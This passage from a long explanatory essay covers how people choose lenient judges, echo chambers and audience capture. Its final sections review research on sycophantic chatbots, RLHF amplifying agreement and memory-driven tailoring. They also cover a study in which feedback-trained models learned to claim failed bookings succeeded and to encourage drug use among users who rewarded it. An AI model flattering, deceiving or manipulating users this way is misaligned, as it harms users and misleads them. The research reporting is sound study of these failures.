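| D | 3 green, 1 red, 6 grey | 1 green, 3 red, 6 grey |
| E | 6 grey, 4 red | 2 grey, 8 red |

Source B is like the silent supervisor. It never produces a red ball, but it is twice as likely to produce a grey one when the truth is "bottom half". Someone who began with even odds and drew a grey ball should lower their estimate of the chance of "top half" to one in three.

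People made several choices between pairs of sources. In the IQ group, 36.4% chose source B over the more informative source A, compared with 17.0% of the control group. Source D is a vaguer version of A, in which most balls are grey and give no information. The share who chose D over A was 13.5 percentage points higher in the IQ group.

The choice between B and E isolates the effect of how bad news looks. Both are equally informative, but B shows good news as a green ball and bad news as a grey one, while E shows the good news as grey. The control group split almost evenly, with 47.2% choosing B. In the IQ group, where people were waiting to hear about their own intelligence, 73.6% chose B, a difference of 26.4 points.

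Castagnetti and Schmacker also looked at each person's choices together, using a statistical model that allows for mistakes. They estimated that 65.5% of the IQ group were trying to get the most information, compared with 89.3% of the control group. The shares who chose the more informative source every time were 40.9% and 53.8%. Most people in the IQ group still seem to have wanted the truth, though a substantial minority seem to have preferred feedback that made it easier to overlook.

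In separate sessions with 229 people, Castagnetti and Schmacker assigned the source at random, so that people who liked silence would not all end up with source B. In the IQ group, people with source A responded about equally to good and bad news. Those with source B partly overlooked bad news, giving it about half the weight they gave good news (0.24 against 0.48, where 1 is the correct response). The control group showed no such bias, although that comparison was less precise.

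In terms of the earlier formula, source B is a judge whose opinion depends on the quality of the work but who tells listeners only part of it. An employee might choose a colleague who goes quiet about weak work over one who says "this is weak", and then fail to notice the silences. The bad-work test would need some care here, because the quiet colleague does approve less when the work gets worse.

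The feedback came from a computer, so nobody was offering approval. The results show that people protect their opinion of themselves when they choose a source of information. An admired supervisor's silence could be harder to ignore than a grey ball, and a further experiment with a human judge would be needed to show how much the wish to be liked adds.

### Dropping critical colleagues

In *Shopping for Confirmation*, Green, Gino and Staats followed about 250 employees of a food processing company in the western United States. The employees rated themselves and each other every December from 2012 to 2014, and every January they listed the colleagues in their network. Employees were more likely to drop a colleague from their network the next year if that colleague had rated them lower than they rated themselves.

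Employees who had to keep working with a colleague who criticized them tended to form new relationships with people who had few links to their usual group. Those who looked for new relationships after criticism performed worse over the following year, which suggests that changing audience can hurt performance. This is close to the case of the employee with two colleagues.

In a laboratory study, 305 students each wrote a short story and rated its creativity from 1 to 10. Each then received a partner's review that rated the story either two points higher or two points lower than the student had. Afterwards, 70.1% of the students with a generous reviewer wanted that partner's advice in a team quiz, compared with 56.2% of those with a harsh one. Students found the harsh reviews more threatening, and this seemed to explain the difference.

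More than half of the students still wanted to work with the person who had marked them down, so the laboratory effect is moderate. The study also does not separate a desire for praise from a desire for confirmation, because the generous reviewers rated the stories higher than the writers did. A second laboratory study, in which the generous review matched the writer's own rating, gave similar results.

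The field study has other weaknesses. Colleagues who are already falling out may rate each other harshly and then part, without the rating causing the break. An employee's existing difficulties may also explain the criticism, the search for new contacts and the poor performance. Green and colleagues presented the work as a poster and a working paper, and the poster does not report the size of the effects in the company.

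Harvard later concluded that Francesca Gino, one of the three researchers, had committed research misconduct in other work, which she denies. That does not show that anything is wrong with this study, but it makes it important to know who collected and handled the data, and the poster does not include that information. The project Many Co-Authors invited all 143 of Gino's co-authors to report where the data in their joint articles came from, but it publishes their answers without checking them. Until an independent team repeats the study, it is best treated as a plausible illustration and given little weight.

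### Choosing friends and being changed by them

Suppose two friends in the office both think a careless report is good enough. They may have become friends because neither would criticise the other's work, or one may have picked up low standards from the other. Researchers call the first process selection and the second influence, and only selection involves changing one's audience. A single survey cannot distinguish the two, because it would find the same two careless friends in either case.

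Researchers can separate selection from influence by following people over time. Suppose that 50% of randomly paired employees agree about what counts as good work. Among pairs who will become friends next year, 60% already agree, and a year into the friendship, 70% do. The first ten-point increase must come from selection, because the friendship had not started. The second looks like influence, provided that pairs who did not become friends have not also grown more alike.

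If the pairs of friends who disagree most drift apart, the remaining pairs will look more alike on average, even though nobody has changed their mind or found a new friend. People leaving their critics would produce this pattern. A researcher who studies only lasting friendships will miss the breakups and may mistake the similarity for influence.

Surveys a year apart also don't show the order of events between them. An employee might lower their standards in March and befriend someone careless in June, or the other way round. Modern network models therefore treat the change between two surveys as the result of many small steps, in each of which one person adds a friend, drops a friend or changes their conduct. The researcher simulates these steps and adjusts the strength of selection and influence until the simulated network resembles the real one.

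These models can also account for people often befriending their friends' friends, which brings similar people together even if none of them is looking for similarity. The estimates still depend on researchers measuring whatever else draws people together or changes them. If a lax new manager takes over a team, its members may become both friendlier with each other and more careless. Researchers who leave the manager out of the model will probably attribute the carelessness to the friendships.

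Research on self-verification suggests that choosing people who agree with us can make us harder for others to influence. In an experiment that Swann describes, he and a colleague seated couples together and gave one partner feedback that contradicted that partner's self-view. People changed their self-view less if their partner shared it. Similarly, the employee whose friends all think the reports are fine may find it easy to dismiss a demanding colleague's criticism.

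People can also end up with an unfavourable audience without quite choosing one. Giesler and colleagues cite a study of college roommates in which mildly depressed students' wish for negative feedback mid-semester was associated with rejection by their roommates at the end of term. Asking for criticism may have made the roommates think less of these students, but the students may also have been harder to live with for other reasons.

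### What makes a strict judge acceptable

In *Tell Me What I Did Wrong*, Finkelstein and Fishbach report that people become more interested in their mistakes as they gain experience. They surveyed 87 students of French about two styles of teaching, one emphasising what students did well and the other emphasising mistakes and how to correct them. On a seven-point scale, advanced students rated their interest in the first style at 4.25 and in the second at 5.45. Beginners were about equally interested in both.

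Advanced students may differ from beginners in many ways, such as how much they like French. Finkelstein and Fishbach therefore tried to make some people feel like experts and others like novices. They asked 73 women how often they had manicures, using answer scales that made an ordinary habit look either frequent or rare. The women then chose between a consultant's comments on what they did well and comments on what they could improve. All of those who felt like experts chose to hear what they could improve, compared with 74% of those who felt like novices.

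The change can happen within minutes. In another of their studies, 26 students who knew no German practised typing German passages. After the first passage, 50% asked for feedback on what they could improve, compared with 82% after the sixth.

Finkelstein and Fishbach think people want feedback for different reasons at different stages. Novices wonder whether a goal is worth pursuing and whether they can reach it, and praise reassures them. Experts have already settled those questions and want to know whether they are improving fast enough. Novices and experts also acted differently after feedback. Members of environmental groups promised Greenpeace an average of $8.53 from a possible $25 lottery prize after reading that their recycling was ineffective, and $2.92 after reading that it was effective. Non-members promised $1.24 after reading that theirs was ineffective and $8.31 after reading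 that it was effective.

The samples were small, and some differences barely reached statistical significance. More importantly, the "negative" feedback in these studies was advice on how to do better, which most novices also wanted. Participants in the manicure study received a tip about nail care, whereas a demanding colleague may say that the whole report is weak. The results suggest that people accept strict judges more readily when the criticism tells them what to change, but the results do not show that experts would choose a reader who only gave low marks.

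Security also seems to help. In a study Swann describes, therapists built warm relationships with their patients, then gave them feedback that matched the patients' views of themselves, some of it very negative. Two weeks later, these patients had higher self-esteem than a comparison group. Swann attributes this to the patients' feeling that someone knew their faults and still liked them. In the laboratory work by Green and colleagues, students who had a chance to affirm their own worth before a harsh review did not find the review threatening and kept the relationship.

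This fits the finding that people accept criticism more easily from a spouse than from someone they have just started dating. A judge can be strict about the work and still make clear that the person is welcome. The employee's demanding colleague might therefore receive more drafts by being kinder to the writers, while judging the drafts just as strictly.

Another approach is accountability, or having to justify one's work or opinions to others, which does not depend on people wanting a strict judge. It works best against audience selection when somebody else chooses the judge, and against tailoring when people don't know the judge's views in advance. In Robin and colleagues' laboratory workplace, workers could move towards the manager's opinion because they had learned what it was. If an employee writes a report for a reader who is equally likely to favour or oppose expanding abroad, recommending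 expansion gains as much approval from a reader who favours it as it loses from one who opposes it, so on average the employee can gain approval only through the quality of the report.

Uncertainty about the judge also affects effort. In the earlier model, where the best effort equals the judge's sensitivity, an employee free to choose went to the soft judge and put in 0.2, instead of the 1 that was best for the other judge. If the employee is equally likely to get either judge and has to finish the work before finding out which, the best effort is the average of the two sensitivities, 0.6, which is three times as much as when the employee could choose.

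An employee who does not know the reader's views might try to avoid criticism by writing a report so bland that nobody could object to it, or by guessing the views from the reader's job. Expecting a reader whose views are unknown gives an employee who is still undecided a reason to consider both sides, but one who has already recommended expansion in public may put the same effort into defending that recommendation.

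## Echo chambers, audience capture and agreeable chatbots

Groups can avoid their critics too. Suppose the employee starts having lunch with several other report writers who admire one another's work and never find fault with a report. The office's demanding readers may just happen to eat elsewhere, or the group may have decided that such readers are failed writers whose opinions are worthless.

### Bubbles and echo chambers

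In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes the two problems named in the title. An epistemic bubble is a network that leaves out relevant voices, often by accident. An echo chamber is a community that gives its members reasons to distrust outsiders, so they trust one another far more than anyone else. To belong, people have to accept the community's core beliefs, which include those reasons for distrust.

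Nguyen illustrates a bubble with someone whose Facebook friends are all intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. This person would hear about every exciting development in opera and avant-garde art but might not learn that their country was sliding into fascism. They chose friends they liked and then relied on those friends for news, without anyone misleading them.

Nguyen draws on Jamieson and Cappella's research on the American radio host Rush Limbaugh to describe echo chambers. Limbaugh attacked the mainstream media as a whole, gave his followers a private vocabulary, and explained away opposing views in terms that made anyone who held them seem untrustworthy. A follower who accepts this has a reason to dismiss critics before hearing them. Nguyen therefore thinks that new evidence, which can burst a bubble, may strengthen an echo chamber.

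Nguyen writes about what people believe, but members of these groups also choose who applauds them. A bubble leaves the employee's regard for demanding readers intact, so if one of them sat down at the lunch table and called a report careless, it would hurt, and the next report might be better. An echo chamber lowers that regard towards zero, so the same remark would hardly bother the employee. If Byrnes is right that an enemy's displeasure can feel good, members might even come to enjoy annoying outsiders, and their friends might applaud them for it.

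Praise from a hand-picked group is also poor evidence. Nguyen imagines someone who believes in the Paleo diet and chooses trusted peers because they believe in it too. Their agreement should count for little, even if each of them reached the belief independently, because the selection guaranteed it. The same applies to praise. If 30% of the office would like the employee's reports, the chance that ten colleagues picked at random would all like them is about six in a million, whereas ten picked because they like the reports are certain to.

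Some people grew up in their echo chamber, so somebody else selected their audience for them. Nguyen argues that such people may reason carefully and still go wrong, because everyone they have learned to trust misleads them.

### How strongly people sort what they read

Estimates of how common echo chambers are depend partly on how researchers define them. According to *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* (2025), systematic reviews have found that researchers define bubbles and echo chambers in many ways, and that their findings are sometimes impossible to compare.

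Selective exposure, or choosing information that agrees with one's existing views, is easier to measure. In a typical experiment, people state an opinion and then pick from a list of articles, half of which support it. In an early version from 1961, mothers said whether they thought heredity or environment mattered more in a child's development, then overwhelmingly chose to hear a speech that took their side.

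In *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009) combined 300 results on people's preference for information that agrees with their views. The average preference was *d* = 0.36, or 0.36 standard deviations. They describe this as a moderate bias that makes people almost twice as likely to select agreeable information as opposing information. Albarracín told the University of Illinois News Bureau that people are willing to seek out the other side close to one time in three.

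The average conceals large differences between situations, as this selection from the meta-analysis shows.

| Situation | Preference for agreeable information (*d*) |
|---|---|
| The issue touches lasting values, as abortion does | 0.51 |
| The issue does not touch lasting values | 0.24 |
| People have little confidence in their view | 0.45 |
| People are very confident in their view | 0.23 |
| People have just seen support for their view | 0.16 |
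| People have seen neither support nor a challenge | 0.38 |
| Opposing information is more useful for the task | −0.39 |

The negative figure means that people preferred the opposing side. For example, someone preparing for a debate wants to know what the opponent will say. Only 11 of the 300 results were of this kind, but they show that people can seek out disagreement when it is useful. The rows on confidence and support fit the earlier finding that people accept criticism more easily when they feel secure.

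Most of this evidence is older than social media. The median publication year was 1981, 84% of the samples were university students, and 86% of the results came from laboratories. Experimenters also usually offered equal amounts of agreeable and opposing material. Outside the laboratory, people may be surrounded by agreeable material before they choose anything, so someone with only a moderate preference for it could still see very little else.

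The meta-analysis also provides little evidence about the desire for approval, because Hart and colleagues found too few suitable studies to examine whether people choose information to make a good impression. Comparing private choices with public ones does not answer the question, because the effect of being seen depends on whom people are trying to impress.

In *Social Influence and News Consumption*, Moehring and Molina (2023) studied whether peers influence which news outlets people follow on Twitter (now X). They recruited 3,757 American users and sent each of them a summary of the political slant of the outlets they followed. A randomly chosen group also received a summary for the people in their network. If people want to match their peers, learning what those peers follow should change what they follow themselves.

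The information shifted participants' beliefs about their peers by 0.12 standard deviations in the direction of the summary. But the slant of the outlets they followed moved 0.01 standard deviations in the opposite direction, which is indistinguishable from no change. Moehring and Molina conclude that interactions with like-minded peers do not contribute much to the demand for polarised news.

This is evidence that echo chambers have less influence than many people suppose, although it covers only some of the ways a network could affect its members. Participants may have followed outlets without reading them. They may also have been unusual, since they were only some of the more than 950,000 users who saw the advertisements.

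Some reluctance to accept unwelcome evidence may even help a group. *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* (Gabriel and O'Connor, 2022) simulates people choosing between two options, one of which succeeds half the time and the other slightly less often. Each person tests whichever option looks better and shares the results with their neighbours. After an unlucky run of early results, the whole group can abandon the better option, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

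Gabriel and O'Connor then made people more likely to reject surprising results. In this version, a person accepts a neighbour's result with probability *λ*ᵗ, where *λ* is how likely the result seemed beforehand and *t* is the person's intolerance. Someone who gave a result a 20% chance would accept it 20% of the time if *t* is 1, but only 4% if *t* is 2.

In the simulation, moderate bias often improved the group's learning, because stubborn members kept testing an option that others would have dropped too soon. When the bias was so strong that members ignored theories they did not favour, the group could split permanently. By analogy, an artist's admirers might sustain a promising new style through a run of bad reviews, as long as they still notice when a piece fails. But the simulation doesn't model the desire for praise, so it can't show whether admirers would notice.

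### How an audience captures a speaker

In the cases so far, people chose whom to listen to within an audience that stayed the same. A large following changes over time, and it can draw the speaker towards its most enthusiastic members. This is called audience capture, and it can happen even if the speaker never sets out to find people who are easier to please.

An imaginary commentator has 100 followers, 80 moderates and 20 enthusiasts. A moderate post earns one unit of applause from each follower. A strident post earns six units from each enthusiast and nothing from the moderates, who scroll past it. The table shows how total applause changes as moderates leave.

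| Followers | Applause for a moderate post | Applause for a strident post |
|---|---|---|
| 80 moderates, 20 enthusiasts | 100 | 120 |
| 40 moderates, 20 enthusiasts | 60 | 120 |
| 0 moderates, 20 enthusiasts | 20 | 120 |

The process has four steps:

1. The commentator tries a strident post and gets more applause than usual, although four followers in five did not like it.
2. The commentator writes more strident posts.
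3. Moderates drift away. Applause for strident posts stays at 120, because the people leaving had never applauded them, so the commentator may not notice the loss.
4. Going back to moderate posts now brings only 60 units, and later only 20. The remaining followers also agree with each other more, so their reactions look like a clear verdict.

Audience capture combines tailoring with audience selection. A commentator changes their posts to suit some of their followers, and the new posts change who follows them. The commentator may therefore end up with different opinions as well as a different audience.

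Complaints can prevent capture. Suppose each moderate answers a strident post with one unit of disapproval instead of silence. With 80 moderates, a strident post is then worth 120 − 80 = 40, compared with 100 for a moderate one. But if moderates leave for some other reason, the strident post becomes worth more once fewer than 50 remain. With 40, it is worth 80 and a moderate post 60. Critics who leave quietly therefore make the speaker more likely to move further away from them.

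Capture also depends on how strongly the enthusiasts react. If each gave a strident post four units instead of six, the post would earn 80 and the commentator would do better to stay moderate. Speakers who care more about a few respected critics than about total applause would also be harder to capture.

The second half of Moehring and Molina's experiment tests one part of this account, that people change their public behaviour to suit their followers. Some participants got a chance to win money in a lottery if they tweeted the summary of their own news outlets. Others got the same chance for tweeting a message that revealed nothing personal. Before anyone tweeted, participants learned how following different outlets would change the slant of their news.

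People were reluctant to publish the summary. They were less than a third as likely to tweet it as the other group were to tweet the harmless message. But those who expected to reveal their outlets were 21% more likely to change at least one of them. The difference between the groups lasted for months, so participants do not seem to have changed their lists just for the occasion.

Participants in the disclosure group mainly shifted their choice of outlets towards the political centre. They were 41% more likely than the others to shift in that direction and 32% more likely to shift towards their peers. The two directions were often the same. When they differed, participants who already followed some news, about 80% of the sample, still moved towards the centre, which suggests that most people wanted to look balanced.

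This result counts against the idea that any visible audience pushes people to extremes. It is compatible with the commentator example, where 80 moderates who might complain are enough to keep the posts moderate. Ordinary users, whose followers may include relatives, colleagues and strangers, were anticipating reactions from all of them. A commentator with a loyal following responds to praise already received, mostly from the people who liked the last post.

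The experiment didn't vary that applause or examine which followers left. To test the whole process, researchers would need to give speakers extra applause at random for some kinds of post, then record what the speakers wrote next and who stopped following them. The researchers would also need to separate the effect of applause from that of income, since a commentator who lives on subscriptions has a financial reason to please enthusiasts.

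### Chatbots that take the user's side

Someone who wants easy approval can now get it from an AI chatbot at any hour, without cultivating friends or a following. Many chatbots show sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. This is partly because companies train them on people's ratings.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

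If someone sides with everyone, their approval depends little on how people behave. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested for this with 1,591 pairs of posts that described the same conflict from opposite sides. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini produced not-at-fault verdicts for both parties in about 25% of the pairs, and in 63% when instructed to put agreement first.

Cheng and colleagues tested how agreeable chatbots affect people by asking 800 participants to talk with a chatbot for eight rounds about a real quarrel from their past. Participants were randomly assigned, half to a version instructed to treat their actions as justified and morally acceptable, and half to a version instructed to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable.

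People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. Their willingness to repair the relationship, for example by apologising, was about half a point lower. They also rated the responses 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions.

In other experiments, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a single reply. In the version of this work published in *Science* in 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues report that participants also wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. An apology was probably appropriate, because the Reddit community had judged the person in these imagined quarrels to be in the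 wrong. It is less clear whether participants should have apologised in the real quarrels, because nobody knows how many of them were at fault.

One of the imagined-quarrel experiments, with 801 people, bears on whether easy praise has less effect when people think less of its source. Cheng and colleagues gave everyone text written by an AI but told some participants that a person had written it. Participants rated the adviser lower for quality and trust when it was labelled as an AI, yet a sycophantic reply shifted their view of the quarrel by about as much as when it was labelled as human.

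People who thought the adviser was objective were more strongly affected. Participants called the sycophantic chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest" about as often as they did the disapproving one. They may have enjoyed its support partly because they took it for an impartial verdict, the kind of assurance Aristotle thought people want from honour.

Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that endorsed people's behaviour with one that condemned it, so the difference between the groups could come from the endorsement, the condemnation or both. Unsurprisingly, people would rather return to a chatbot that had not just called their behaviour unacceptable. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took neutral replies as quiet approval.

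### Comparing flattery with neutral advice

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. To produce the neutral replies, they had a model write without instructions to take a side, then used a second step to remove any remaining validation. One experiment, with 1,099 participants, compared the two versions after a single conversation about a conflict. The sycophantic version did not make people blame the other person more or make them less able to see that person's point of view.

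This null result suggests that condemnation may account for some of the effect in the earlier experiments. It does not overturn them, because someone can blame a friend for behaving badly and still apologise for their own part.

Ibrahim and colleagues also let people choose between chatbots, in an experiment with 500 participants. Each person described a personal problem and had a short conversation about it with each of three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, in random order. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% of participants picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance.

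Participants who chose the agreeable chatbot were more likely to say that it understood them best. They also found it easier to talk to than people who chose the challenging chatbot found theirs. They were no more likely than other participants to say that their chatbot gave the most useful advice, and people who preferred the challenging chatbot more often said that its advice was the most objective. This demonstrates audience selection fairly directly, since participants tried all three chatbots and most kept the one that agreed with them, although 45% preferred something else.

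More flattery does not always earn more approval. Naveed and Fain compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one with no special instructions, one told to be mildly sycophantic, one told to be strongly sycophantic, and an "objective" one told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. In the study, 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of the versions and rated it.

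On a five-point scale, the objective version scored lower than the ordinary one by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. The sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one. The ordinary model was already quite agreeable, siding with users' stated views 72% of the time in one test of opinions about language research, so extra flattery may have added little. With only about 50 people per version, the experiment could also have missed a small difference.

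Users' ratings were a poor guide to reliability. In a separate test, Naveed and Fain asked the model factual questions and had a simulated user repeatedly argue for a wrong answer. The objective version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one. The human users may have disliked the objective version's tone more than its disagreement, and the experiment can't separate the two.

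The objective version was unpopular, but it did not change people's opinions more often than the ordinary one. Participants revised their rating of a policy after about 37% of conversations, with no significant difference between versions. Their confidence fell after 14% of conversations with the objective version and 4% with the ordinary one, although this difference was only borderline significant once Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested.

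A second experiment resembled the case of the employee with two readers. Another 198 people drafted emails, such as a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, then asked one of the four versions for feedback and revised their drafts. People with the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with about 9 with the ordinary one.

The extra words did not significantly improve the final emails, which an AI grader scored from 0 to 5 without knowing which version had given the feedback. Emails written with the objective version probably scored between 0.13 points worse and 0.18 points better than those written with the ordinary one. Easy praise therefore did these writers little harm, but a short complaint leaves less room for improvement than a long report, where a missed error can undermine the conclusion.

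### When the easiest approver is always there

A chatbot could also change how people value approval from others. Ibrahim and colleagues first asked what kinds of support people want from whom. Participants said understanding and validation were much more important to get from someone close to them than from an AI, but they valued practical information about equally from both. After talking to the sycophantic chatbot, people rated it higher than the neutral one for understanding and validation, the support they mostly hope to get from friends and family, but no higher for information.

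In an experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot had small effects. Those who had just discussed a problem with it expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the problem (*d* = 0.18). They were also more inclined to feel that they had already talked about it enough (*d* = 0.26), so they may never discuss it with a friend who would have disagreed with them.

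Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults to see whether such effects build up. Those in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of the chatbot. Many of the topics involved doing something questionable, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, so agreement could do some harm.

People who used the sycophantic version were almost as willing to ask it for advice as to ask their friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than for people who used the neutral version. Those who used the sycophantic version were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, scoring 5.51 compared with 5.70 for the neutral group.

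Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged human company. People who used the neutral version felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot, compared with 0.13 points for those who used the sycophantic version. This narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction, but such an analysis cannot prove that one caused the other.

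After three weeks, participants had become more willing to ask a sycophantic chatbot for advice, but they had not withdrawn from people who might disagree with them. The chatbot had no detectable effect on how much time they spent with others, how understood they felt by them, or how willing they were to admit that they might be wrong. It also did not lead them to rate themselves more favourably against the average person.

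## Language models that adapt to the person judging them

Companies usually finish training a chatbot using people's opinions of its answers. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot writes two answers to the same request and a rater picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict what raters will like. The company then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher with the reward model. The rater's judgement is the only check on an answer in this procedure. If raters like an answer because it agrees with them, the training rewards agreement just as it would reward accuracy.

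### Why raters reward agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 of these choices from a dataset collected by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, then estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being chosen. Raters favoured truthful answers and, other things being equal, also favoured answers that matched the user's views. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, although no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

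Raters may reward agreement partly because they can't tell that the user is wrong. In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers a user's misconception with two replies, one correcting it with an explanation and one convincingly endorsing it. The workers, who could not look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. They had no position of their own to defend, since the misconception was someone else's.

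Later evidence suggests that raters' preference for agreeable answers is fairly weak. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared preferred and rejected answers in three datasets. In Anthropic's dataset, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In Community Alignment, which sampled raters from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference was also often strongest where the user was right and agreeing was appropriate.

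Training can still turn a weak preference into a strong habit, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically. Suppose a user has said something false, and the model can either agree or correct them. If a share *p* of raters prefer agreement, and all agreeing answers are equally good in other respects, as are all corrections, training multiplies the odds that the model agrees by

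(*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵝ,

where *β* measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Take a model that agreed 20% of the time before training, and suppose that 60% of raters prefer agreement. Gentle training, with *β* = 1, raises the model's rate of agreement to 27%. With *β* = 5 it reaches 65%. If only 40% of raters preferred agreement, the same hard training would cut it to about 3%.

Shapira and colleagues then tested real reward models on questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For roughly 30–40% of the questions, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than corrections. As the researchers chose the top-scoring answer from more attempts, the model agreed more often on those questions and less often on the rest.

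Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must contribute to it as well as human ratings. Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write marking criteria for pleasant-sounding values such as supportiveness. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. A small model trained separately on each of 20 such sets of criteria wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite values. The researchers picked values likely to cause trouble, so the gap does not show how common the problem is.

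### Matching a user's identity

Users often tell a language model what they think, which gives it the information it needs to tailor its answers to them. As Sharma and colleagues describe, Perez and colleagues tested models in 2022 on multiple-choice questions in which an imaginary user first described their views on politics, philosophy or language research. The models tended to choose the answer that matched those views.

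*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) repeated these tests with PaLM, a family of Google models. Answers that matched the user's view became 19.8% more common as the model grew from 8 to 62 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and a further 10.0% at 540 billion. Training the smallest model to follow instructions raised the rate by 26.0%. The questions had no correct answer, so the models were not simply deferring to users who knew better.

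ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can keep notes from earlier conversations and add them to later ones, so users no longer have to introduce themselves. To test the effect of such notes, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks for whatever they would normally ask one. The researchers then asked five models about ten everyday conflicts adapted from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues had used. Forum readers had again judged the writers to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest any fault.

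| Model | Sycophantic answers with no information about the user | Estimated change with a memory profile | Estimated change with the full conversation history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points | +12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points | +2 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points | +4 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | no significant change | +25 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

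In three of the models, the short profile had a larger effect than the full history from which the researchers had distilled it. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the user. Llama 4 Scout also became 15 points more sycophantic when the earlier conversations had nothing to do with the user, so some of the effect is not adaptation to a person.

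Jain and colleagues tested tailoring more directly by having two of the models explain political topics and asking the students to rate how closely each explanation reflected their own views. Conversation history brought the explanations closer to a student's views only when the model could infer the student's politics. In those cases, the ratings rose by about 0.25 to 0.5 on a four-point scale.

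Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages, each written for a particular invented user. Adding a one-paragraph description of that user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average, while a description of somebody else had little effect. The rate rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini.

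The models also responded to how open the user seemed to disagreement. Without any profile, they wrongly agreed with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to it and 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models for sycophancy caused by stored memories and report a median failure rate of 97% in *PersistBench*. They built the test by searching for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so the result shows that the right memories can mislead almost any of these models, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

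### Learning which users reward bad advice

A model can also learn from users' ratings to treat a few users differently from the rest. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training.

In each round, the model talked with users simulated by another language model, which also produced their reactions. The researchers converted especially good and bad reactions into thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They then trained the model to give more answers like the approved ones and fewer like the disapproved ones, and used the updated model in the next round. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, suits this feedback because it requires only a rating of a single answer, which is what real users usually give.

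Williams and colleagues used four kinds of task, with about 128,000 different opening situations in total.

| Task | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Describes a strong urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | Encourage it, sometimes with advice on how to go about it |
| Booking help | Asks for a flight or other booking, but the booking tool fails and the user cannot see this | Say that the booking succeeded, ignore the error, or talk the user out of booking |
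| Advice on an action | Is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
| Political questions | Reveals an opinion while asking a question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At first, every simulated user rewarded this behaviour. The model was almost entirely well behaved at the start, apart from some of its advice on actions, but harmful answers appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme.

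Not everyone would thank a therapist for encouraging a drug habit, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy task with a mixed population, in which most users rewarded good advice and only a small share rewarded bad advice. The background descriptions made those who rewarded bad advice seem gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the others seem independent. Even when only 2% of users rewarded bad advice, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while behaving normally with everyone else. It gave different advice in two almost identical conversations that differed only in the user's character traits. The result did not depend on the descriptions calling anyone gullible.

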